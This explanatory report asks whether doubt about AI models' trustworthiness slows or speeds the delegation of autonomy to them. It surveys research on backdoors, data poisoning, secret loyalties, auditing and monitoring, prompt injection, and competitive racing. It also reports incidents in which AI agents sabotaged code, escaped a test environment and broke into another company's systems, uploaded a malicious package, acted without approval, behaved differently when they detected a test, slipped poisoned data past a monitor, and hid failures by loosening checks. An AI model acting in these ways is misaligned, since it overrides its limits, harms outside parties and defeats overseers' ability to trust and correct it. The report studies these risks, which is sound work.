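# Does doubt about whether AI models can be trusted slow or speed the handing over of autonomy to them?

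## What it means to delegate to a model that cannot be fully verified

A company that runs an online payment service changes its software many times a week. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can write a change, test it and install it on the live system customers use. The company has to decide whether the agent may install changes alone or must wait for an engineer to approve them. Waiting delays each change, but if the agent doesn't wait, a faulty or malicious change can reach customers before anyone has looked at it.

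The engineers who decide how much autonomy to give a model usually cannot establish whether it will do what they intend. They did not train it, and the people who did cannot simply read its aims from the billions of numbers that make it up. In this report, "doubt" means uncertainty about whether a model will do what its user intends, including whether someone has tampered with it.

People disagree about how doubt affects the decision to delegate. Some think it makes deployers (the companies, agencies and armed forces that use models) more careful, so they hand over less autonomy. Others reply that careful deployers fall behind their rivals, so deployers delegate despite their doubt or even hurry because of it. Still others think the total amount of autonomy handed over matters less than how doubt changes which tasks deployers delegate and whose models they use.

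### Degrees of delegation

The payment company has four options. It can use the agent as an adviser that proposes changes for an engineer to make. It can let the agent make changes itself, with an engineer approving each one. It can let the agent act under supervision, installing changes without asking while an engineer watches and can step in. Or it can let the agent act alone, with people looking only when something breaks. Delegation of autonomy means letting an AI system act or make decisions without a person approving each one, so it begins with the third option.

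The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces autonomy scales to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. For today's AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails or reaches a situation that someone has marked as risky. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

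The level of autonomy on paper can differ from the level in practice. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the approver's role. An engineer who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day has delegated the decision, even if the policy requires human approval. Supervision can weaken in the same way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and staff read about 50 of them.

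Whether an action can be undone matters as much as the model's level of autonomy. An engineer can undo a bad page layout in a minute, but nobody can reliably recover payments already sent. A deployer might sensibly let the same model act alone on the layout and only advise on the payments.

### Reasons to distrust a model

The simplest reason is that the model is unreliable. It attempts the task and gets it wrong, as a tired engineer might, without any hidden aim.

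A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend and that nobody planted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents under controlled conditions. If the payment company's model is merely unreliable, its mistakes will be scattered and a second check will catch many of them, but a misaligned model may make its errors where the checks are weakest.

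A compromised model is one that someone has deliberately altered to serve a purpose hidden from its users. *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's goals. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests, and so does a crude political slant, because it appears in answer after answer. A backdoor is harder to find because its hidden behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present. A secret loyalty is a planted, concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. The most sophisticated kind needs no fixed trigger because the model itself determines when to act, which Banerjee and Aarne thought current models could not yet do.

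Their report opens with an invented case similar to the payment company's. In 2028 Chinese intelligence officers corrupt a widely used coding agent so that it slips subtle flaws into American software, rarely enough that they pass for ordinary errors. The developer finds out nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, and companies have to rewrite years of work. The scenario is speculative, but it shows why reversibility is hard to judge in advance, since changes that are each easy to undo when made can become hard to undo once they accumulate.

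Two further reasons for distrust can apply even to a model that was sound when it left its developer. The first is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in the web pages, emails or other people's code that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The second is that a supplier running the model on its own computers can change it later, so earlier tests covered a different model from the one now in use. Distrust of a supplier was part of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in 2026. Deployers can avoid unannounced changes by running their own copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but they still can't be sure what went into it.

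### Why testing does not settle the matter

Testing is a good way to detect ordinary unreliability. If a model fails once in a thousand tasks, a million trials will turn up about a thousand failures. If a model completes *n* independent trials without failing, a standard rule of thumb puts its true failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. The rule assumes that the trials resemble the work the model will later do.

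A backdoor breaks that assumption. Suppose a deployer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model contains one, and that a random test has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the trigger. After *n* clean tests, Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of a backdoor as

p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p)],

where *p* is the initial 1 percent and *q* the chance of hitting the trigger. With a million clean tests the answer is 0.999 percent. The deployer has learned almost nothing, because a sound model and a compromised one would both have passed.

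Planting a backdoor may also take fewer poisoned documents than researchers once assumed. They had thought an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training text, which for a large model is an enormous amount. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was easy to measure because it made the models produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

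The experiment is limited because 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than inserting a subtle flaw into payment software. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that size alone protects a model.

Developers can also inspect the training data, but recent findings on this are mixed too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which Claude had to write training examples that would make a small research model misaligned, yet get past a monitor resembling those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor it had to beat, and such a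 monitor is one of several defences. An outsider would rarely have that advantage, but an insider might. Banerjee and Aarne similarly argue that people who poison public text from outside cannot control whether it survives filtering, while someone inside the company can study the filters first.

Auditors can also miss poisoned data if they test it by training a model on that data alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on 5,000 poisoned examples linked to an innocuous habit, answering in German. Trained on those examples alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72 percent of the time if the trigger was present, and never on the control prompts. The effect was smaller in a version that involved misaligned behaviour, a rise from 6.7 to 15.7 percent.

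A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

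Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30 percent figure might therefore overstate how often they would misbehave in the real world, and Anthropic is cautious about generalising from it.

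Evaluations can also make a model look safer than it is. Pistillo and colleagues cite Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained in conditions where it could learn to cheat. It attacked outside systems in simulated exercises, but standard alignment evaluations did not distinguish it from production models.

Audits can catch some bad models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an automated auditing agent examine models that might be sabotaging Anthropic. They identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either of the two benign models. However, the test covered only five models, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The result therefore gives a deployer some assurance against a model that sabotages openly, but much less against one that conceals its sabotage.

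### Secret loyalties, and whether they are easier to catch

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, treat secret loyalties as a separate problem from open ones. A model with a secret loyalty serves the interests of a person or body they call its principal, which might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Customers, journalists and regulators can object to an open loyalty, such as a published rule that the model must favour its maker, but a secret one is designed to be hidden from them, so it calls for technical defences.

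A model's loyalty to a principal can vary in how often it affects behaviour and in how much it leaves to the model's judgement. In the narrowest form, a fixed signal triggers a fixed action, while in the broadest, the model looks for chances to help its principal in every situation. Real cases can be hard to classify. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, and an accident of training and a planted preference would have looked much the same from the outside.

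Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained narrow loyalties into models of three sizes and tried to detect them by questioning the models and observing their behavior. Auditors did better once they knew whom the models were loyal to, but detection rates stayed low. Inspecting the training data reliably identified the poisoned samples, but this helps developers more than deployers, who seldom see that data.

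Dave Banerjee, co-author of the integrity report, argues that secret loyalties are nonetheless easier to defend against than misalignment. The most important of his five reasons is that secret loyalties should not be correlated across companies, because one principal is unlikely to get inside every leading developer. A government that suspects one company's model can therefore give the same work to rival models and look for discrepancies. It can't rely on this check to catch misalignment, because if aligning models is very hard, every company may have failed at it.

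Banerjee's other reasons depend on a loyalty having a human author. Defenders can imitate the attack on their own models and learn what traces it leaves. They can watch what staff ask AI research agents to do, since the attacker will probably need such an agent's help. Once they catch a culprit, they can lock that person out. The list of plausible principals is also short. Banerjee counts about 25 of high priority, and between 500 and 2,000 if he includes every insider with access to training.

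The short list is less helpful than it sounds, because Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed even when they knew the name. Cross-checking is more useful, but it needs rival models good enough to spot a subtle flaw, and Banerjee himself thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead. The categories also overlap. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, since such an agent might tamper with its successor's training.

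The more autonomy a model has, the more an attacker gains by controlling it, as Kwon points out in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. A payment company that gives its agent more freedom therefore makes the agent a better target and has more reason to doubt it than before, even if the model has not changed.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about doubt and delegation often slide between three statements:

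- Doubt reduces delegation, compared with what deployers would do if they had no doubt.
- Delegation grows despite doubt.
- Doubt itself causes more delegation.

Suppose the payment company has doubts about the model all year, but lets its agent install 10 percent of software changes without approval in January and 40 percent in December. Delegation grew despite the doubt, but the growth alone doesn't show whether doubt reduced or increased delegation. That depends on how much of the same work the company would have delegated to a model it fully trusted. If that would have been 60 percent by December, doubt reduced delegation by 20 percentage points. If it would have been only 30 percent, doubt increased delegation by 10 points.

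To show that doubt reduces delegation, a researcher needs a comparison, such as between deployers who differ only in how much they trust their models, or between how much one deployer delegates before and after news that changes its trust in a model but not the model's usefulness. Surveys in which companies name distrust as an obstacle are weaker evidence, because a company can name an obstacle and delegate anyway.

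It is much easier to show that delegation grew despite doubt than to show that doubt affected its growth. The first takes two measurements some time apart and signs that the doubt persisted, and Pistillo and colleagues supply both for Anthropic. By the company's own estimate, the share of its AI research and development work led by Claude rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, while industry leaders openly said that nobody had solved alignment. People still made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. These figures cannot show what Anthropic would have delegated to a model it fully trusted.

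The claim that doubt causes delegation is the hardest to support, because the evidence would have to indicate that a deployer delegated more because it was unsure. Examples would be meeting minutes in which managers give their uncertainty as a reason to hurry, or a rise in autonomy that follows bad news about a model and has no better explanation. Rising delegation under competitive pressure is not enough, since the same pressure might lead a company with no doubts to delegate as much or more.

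In one limited case, doubt about AI agents has already led developers to delegate more to AI. Developers monitor their coding agents partly because they do not fully trust them, but the agents produce far more work than people can read, so the developers give most of the monitoring to other AI systems.

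## The view that doubt slows delegation

People who expect doubt to slow delegation argue that the company using a model bears the consequences when it fails. If the payment company's agent installs a change that sends money to the wrong accounts, the company has to refund its customers and explain the error to its regulator. That gives it a reason to want an engineer to check the change first, even if it doesn't care about AI safety in general.

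In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general forecast partly on this reasoning. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to spread most slowly where errors can do serious harm. One obstacle is the "capability-reliability gap," in which a system may be able to do a task long before anyone can count on it to succeed every time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself because losing did no harm, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only move them into harder conditions in small, safe steps.

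Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible, and that ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business.

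Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving firms. Waymo deployed cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for a lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety records helped cause the commercial results. But the evidence covers only a handful of companies, and regulators revoked Cruise's licence, so the case is at least as much evidence for the effect of regulation as for the effect of the market.

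Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, but Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, makes a similar argument about armed forces. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026). Commanders whose lives depend on a weapon have a strong reason to reject an unreliable one. It is also hard to work out how to test large language models for such uses, and Horowitz doubts that a weapon run by one would pass the Pentagon's review.

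This kind of caution depends on how reliable people think a system is, and they may be wrong. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes early "hype periods" in which users overrate a technology and stop looking for its errors, and later "trust gaps" in which they underrate it. If AI follows this pattern, deployers will doubt systems least in the early period, when doubt is most warranted.

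### The value of waiting

An unsure deployer can also wait and learn, and would rather let someone else go first. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises his view that systems have to fail in real conditions before developers can correct the failures, and that people may be reluctant to be the test subjects.

Suppose the payment company thinks there is a 10 percent chance (*p*) that its agent has a serious fault, which would cost $5 million (*L*). If the agent is sound, letting it act alone is worth $1 million over the coming year, so a month's delay costs about $83,000 (*c*). Let *d* be the chance that a month of further trials exposes the fault, if there is one. Waiting is better than delegating now when

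p × d × L > (1 − p) × c.

The left side is the expected loss that waiting prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit the company gives up by waiting. With these numbers, the company should wait if the trials have more than a 15 percent chance of exposing a fault.

Trials could easily do that well against ordinary unreliability. Against a backdoor with a rare trigger, however, *d* is close to zero, so the company would pay for the delay and learn almost nothing. It would do better to delegate at once, because the expected gain of $900,000 exceeds the expected loss of $500,000. The value of waiting is therefore a good reason for caution about unreliable models, but not about compromised ones unless better methods of inspection are on the way. Waiting is also worth less if the company can cheaply undo the harm, and deployers can't learn from each other's experience if they all wait.

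### Friction from law, regulators and staff

A manager who wants to delegate may have to persuade other people first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* (2025), American banks have to satisfy rules on where a model came from and how well they can explain its output, and stricter standards under the health privacy law led to delays and greater caution in health care. Insurers could also slow delegation, because an insurer that can't estimate how often agents fail can raise its premium or exclude the risk. Even a manager who has no doubts would then have to pay more for insurance or go without cover for those failures.

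Liability is another reason for caution. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that employees are careful partly because misusing their authority could end their careers. A model has no career to lose, so the consequences of its actions fall on the people and institutions around it, which gives them a reason to restrict what it can do alone. But liability affects the model only through those restrictions. If the organisation hasn't put them in place before the model acts, liability only determines who pays afterwards.

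The Council on Foreign Relations went further and warned that poor security threatened to stall the adoption of AI. OpenAI's Atlas browser proved vulnerable to prompt injection as soon as it launched in October 2025. The Council argued that if a leading developer could not protect its flagship product against a known attack, companies could not trust agents with sensitive operations and would confine them to sandboxes, closed environments where they can do little damage. It told executives who feared that safeguards would give China an advantage that security slows premature deployment but speeds adoption in the long run, because people will use what they trust.

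The prediction about sandboxes fits poorly with a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, cites the survey as a sign that companies' controls have fallen behind the models they use. The Council itself listed deployment that outpaces security controls among its concerns. Companies may well delegate despite worrying about security.

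Slow adoption is not always a result of doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, largely because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Owners who trusted electricity completely could still have needed that time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the forecast of slow diffusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect models to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. That could be true whether or not deployers trust their models, so only part of the case for slow diffusion is evidence about doubt.

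### When a better model leads a firm to deploy less

Sukwoong Choi, an information systems researcher, states the self-interest argument mathematically. He starts from the premise that the most valuable uses of AI often need the most access. An agent that suggests page layouts needs only the layout files, while one that repairs payment faults may need customer records and the right to change live systems. If a company has not learned to limit that access, an attacker who takes control of a more capable agent can do more damage.

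In Choi's model, a single firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on defending it (*d*, which here means money). It takes three other quantities as given: the AI's capability (θ), the severity of the loss if a breach occurs (λ), and the organisation's readiness to use AI productively (μ). Its profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

The first term is the benefit of deployment, and the second is the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the expected loss from a breach, which is the probability of a successful attack, α/(α + d), multiplied by the damage, λαθ. The damage depends on capability because Choi assumes that access grows in step with capability. The last term is security spending.

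The firm spends on security until another dollar would save only a dollar of expected loss. If λθ is above 1, this gives d = α(√(λθ) − 1). Otherwise the possible loss is too small to justify any spending. Substituting this back into the profit formula gives the most profitable level of deployment:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ) if λθ > 1,

α* = μ + θ(1 − λ) if λθ ≤ 1.

A firm with no security worries would always choose a higher level of deployment, θ + μ. Doubt therefore reduces deployment at every level of capability, and the reduction grows as the AI improves.

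More surprisingly, Choi finds that a better model can reduce deployment. This happens when breaches cause large losses (λ > 1) and capability is still small relative to those losses (θ < λ). In that range, each improvement adds more to the cost of security than to productivity. Once θ exceeds λ, the reverse is true, because the benefit rises in proportion to capability while the security cost rises only with its square root.

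To illustrate, Choi scaled λ to IBM's estimates of what a data breach costs in different industries, with the 2024 global average of $4.88 million set to 1, and set μ to 2. These are his results for the most profitable level of deployment, with the level for a firm that has no security worries added for comparison:

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security worries | 2.50 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
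| Retail (λ = 0.71) | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Financial services (λ = 1.25) | 1.88 | 1.76 | 1.84 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
| Health care (λ = 2.00) | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.68 |

The health care firm cuts deployment by a third as capability rises from 0.5 to 2. The retail firm deploys more with every improvement but falls further behind the firm with no worries. So delegation can keep growing even as doubt holds back more of it. A firm may also refuse an upgrade. With these numbers, the financial firm would be slightly worse off moving from a model of capability 0.5 to one of capability 2, so it keeps the old one.

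Better governance removes the effect in either of two ways. The firm can reduce λ, for instance by dividing up its data so that one breach exposes only a small part. Once λ is 1 or less, improvements in the AI never reduce deployment. If the health care firm reached the retail firm's λ, its deployment at θ = 2 would rise from 1.00 to 2.62. Or the firm can give each agent only the access its task requires. If access no longer grows with capability, θ drops out of the damage term and every improvement leads to more deployment. Spending more on everyday monitoring neither reduces λ nor limits access, and rebuilding a company's controls can take years.

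The numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate how much AI any industry uses. Choi knows of no dataset that records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability, so nobody has tested the central assumption at scale. The model covers a single period and a passive attacker, combines all uses of AI into one number, and leaves out how AI might help defenders. The firm in the model also knows its expected loss, whereas a real company has to guess it and may guess too low.

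The most important limit of Choi's analysis for this question is that the firm has no competitors. Choi acknowledges that if rivals improve their controls and adopt a frontier model, a firm might follow them even if it would have been better off keeping its old model. An industry could then deploy more AI than is good for it.

### Suspicion as a restraint on rivals

If doubt restrains deployers, a state could gain by making its rivals doubt their models. Suppose an army expects to gain 100 from using a sound planning model and to lose 1,000 from using a compromised one. The army should use the model only if it puts the chance of compromise below about 9 percent. An adversary who raises that estimate from 5 to 10 percent could therefore stop the army from using the model without tampering with it. This would be most useful to the adversary in a crisis, when commanders have no time to check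 the model's advice.

Published research may already be creating some of this doubt. After researchers found that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the discovery "fundamentally undermines confidence in model integrity". The reported sabotage of technology that the Soviet Union imported during the Cold War is a possible precedent for deliberately creating doubt to slow delegation.

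But suspicion is hard to confine to a rival, because a state's own commanders can read the same research. The rival can also respond by inspecting its models more closely or building its own. Fear can even push a state towards more automation. Horowitz argues that nuclear-armed states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI if they are not confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. An adversary that undermined this confidence could make its rival more willing to rely on a model it distrusts. Horowitz stresses that there is still little evidence on AI in nuclear forces.

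### Where self-interest fails to produce caution

The self-interest argument assumes that a deployer's mistakes harm the deployer itself. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. OpenAI had chosen the test and the containment, but the intrusion happened to Hugging Face.

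Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms race to cut safety when they can pass the cost to others. They list American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation, and argue that these races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost. Choi calculates that if a breach at the financial firm costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm, a regulator who could control only deployment would cut deployment from 1.84 to 0.26. The firm, though cautious by its own standards, deploys about seven times as much as the regulator would allow.

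Harm that nobody notices doesn't make people more cautious either. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell what failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, but competition from TikTok has pushed other platforms to rely on them more. Subtle software flaws resemble the social media case. DeBardeleben describes how an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation could loosen the error tolerance until the run finishes, hiding the evidence that something was wrong. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market forces naturally keep AI systems running, but that protection against secret tampering gets too little attention.

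Hidden faults also weaken the idea that a model must first earn trust on minor tasks, since a deceptive model could behave well until it was given important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and adding defences outside it. The evidence so far only partly supports this view, since auditors have caught some bad models but standard evaluations have missed at least one.

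Finally, caution requires someone with the authority to refuse. The Pentagon has such people for some weapons, since its policy gives senior leaders a formal role in decisions about certain autonomous systems (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Many civilian users have no equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor found that institutions making predictions about people, such as who will reoffend, mostly still used decades-old statistical techniques, partly for safety reasons. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, objects that they looked at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may deliberate for months over an official tool for predicting sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one study cited in the reply already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement.

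A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, so such cases are evidence about advice more than autonomy. But individuals can hand over autonomy just as informally. Schneider told Horowitz that he had grown tired of approving each action by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had found a setting that let it proceed without asking. He said it had been "totally fine so far". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Scaling Intelligence*, an agent at Meta posted incorrect guidance on an internal forum in March 2026 without its operator's approval. Another employee followed the guidance and exposed sensitive data for nearly two hours.

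Horowitz worries more about senior leaders trusting AI tools too much in strategic decisions than about unreliable drones. The training and procedures that make soldiers careful with a weapon do not necessarily apply to their commanders.

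## The view that competition overrides doubt

Suppose the payment company still has an engineer approve every change, but a competitor starts letting its agent install changes alone. The competitor releases new features weeks earlier and spends less on staff. The payment company trusts its agent no more than before, but it now loses customers by being cautious, so it may accept a risk it would have refused without competitors. The weaker form of the argument is that competition makes companies delegate despite their doubt, and the stronger form is that doubt itself gives them a reason to hurry.

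### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, express the weaker claim mathematically. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe.

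A firm that goes slowly loses only time if it has no rivals, but with nine rivals it will probably lose the race to build AGI. Safety work also looks less worthwhile to a firm in a crowded race if the danger comes mainly from whichever system arrives first, because the winner's precautions matter most and the winner will probably be another firm. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

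They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an invented example, four firms are racing for a prize worth 100 to the winner. There is a 50 percent chance that the winner's AGI instead causes a catastrophe in which every firm loses 150, so winning is worth −25 on average. A firm that drops out still faces an expected loss of 75, because one of the other three will build AGI anyway. If it stays in, it has a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 50 on average, which reduces its expected loss to 62.5. All four would be better off if they all stopped, but none gains by stopping alone. As Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

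This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but in a market with few firms it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because the firms can then spend more on safety as well as on speed. Cutting funding therefore would not always make the race safer.

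The effect of adding competitors depends on how a model represents the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn analysed players whose unsafe activity threatens them all if it crosses an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two players, and adding more reduces recklessness. Rivalry is also not the only thing that can make a firm go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates it from two other causes, firms' impatience and the harm they do to others.

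A more serious limit of these models, when applied to delegation, is that their catastrophe harms firms that abstain as much as firms that take part. But if the payment company's competitor has an agent that makes a costly mistake, the competitor pays for it, and some of its customers may move to the payment company. Caution protects the payment company from its own agent's mistakes, so it has no reason to join a race it expects to lose money on. Competition can still make it less careful, but only up to the value of the business it would otherwise lose.

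### Selection without a change of mind

Competition could increase delegation even if no manager gave in to competitive pressure. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI meets the three conditions for natural selection: AI agents vary, new versions resemble the ones before them, and some versions spread faster than others. He expects that companies and countries that refuse to give AI more decisions "will simply be outcompeted".

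In a hypothetical market, cautious companies hold 90 percent of sales and grow by 5 percent a year, while companies that delegate freely hold 10 percent and grow by 15 percent. The companies that delegate freely have about 22 percent of the market after ten years and slightly more than half after 25. Delegation rises across the industry even though no company changes its policy. The example also suggests that selection alone is slow, but Hendrycks expects it to speed up as companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones.

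His account of how oversight ends is less clearly a case of competition overriding doubt. He imagines people checking an AI system's work carefully at first, then dropping the checks to save money after months or years without needing to correct anything. By then they have stopped doubting the system. They may be wrong to trust it, since a clean record is almost no evidence against a backdoor with a rare trigger, but they are not knowingly taking a risk to keep up with a rival.

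Selection can also favour caution. Waymo outlasted Cruise in self-driving cars partly because crashes are public and regulators act on them. A company that delegates too much will outgrow careful rivals only while its mistakes stay hidden, harm other people instead or do less damage than the time saved is worth. Hendrycks's historical evidence is about developers who gave up a safeguard to gain performance. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while the deep-learning systems that overtook it are more versatile and much harder to explain. Developers knowingly accepted the loss of transparency, which supports the weaker claim, although a chess program could do little damage.

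### When believing in a race is enough

Armed forces can rush AI into use because they believe they are in an arms race, even if they are not. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that political scientists usually reserve "arms race" for abnormally fast growth in military spending, above 10 percent a year by one definition. American defence spending on AI was about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre nevertheless warns that a country that believes it is in a race may field AI systems before it has finished testing them. Suppose each of two armies would test properly as long as it expected the other to do so. A false rumour that one had stopped could then lead both to stop.

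Scharre's clearest example of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre mentions no rival aircraft. The case shows that an armed force will override its doubts to meet a deadline, but deadlines can have causes other than competition.

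Scharre also gives a reason to question Horowitz's claim that armed forces demand unusually high reliability. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Commanders regard some accidents as a normal part of training and of using new equipment. They may want reliable weapons but still accept unreliable ones if the alternative is having none.

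In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought expects armed forces to be careful with fully autonomous systems but warns that "competitive pressures could easily lead to rushed adoption without adequate safeguards". In a crisis that seems to threaten a country's existence, poorly vetted AI might look like "a lesser evil". It adds that officials may find it easy to dismiss the danger of a coup as speculative. That danger is harder for commanders to see than a rival's new drones, because a secret loyalty in their own drones is only a hypothesis until someone finds it. These are forecasts about AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025, though the Pentagon already treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment in its January 2026 strategy.

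Some critics think that people who profit from haste are encouraging the belief in a race. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI. They compare this with the early nuclear age. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped devise formal risk limits during the Cold War and recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that if the United States could set explicit limits during a real arms race, rivalry with China is a poor reason to let AI developers choose their own.

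Their criticism weakens the claim that competition leaves deployers no choice. It is weaker evidence that the pressure is imaginary, because an official who believes a self-interested warning may hurry just as much as one with good evidence.

### Whether doubt itself produces haste

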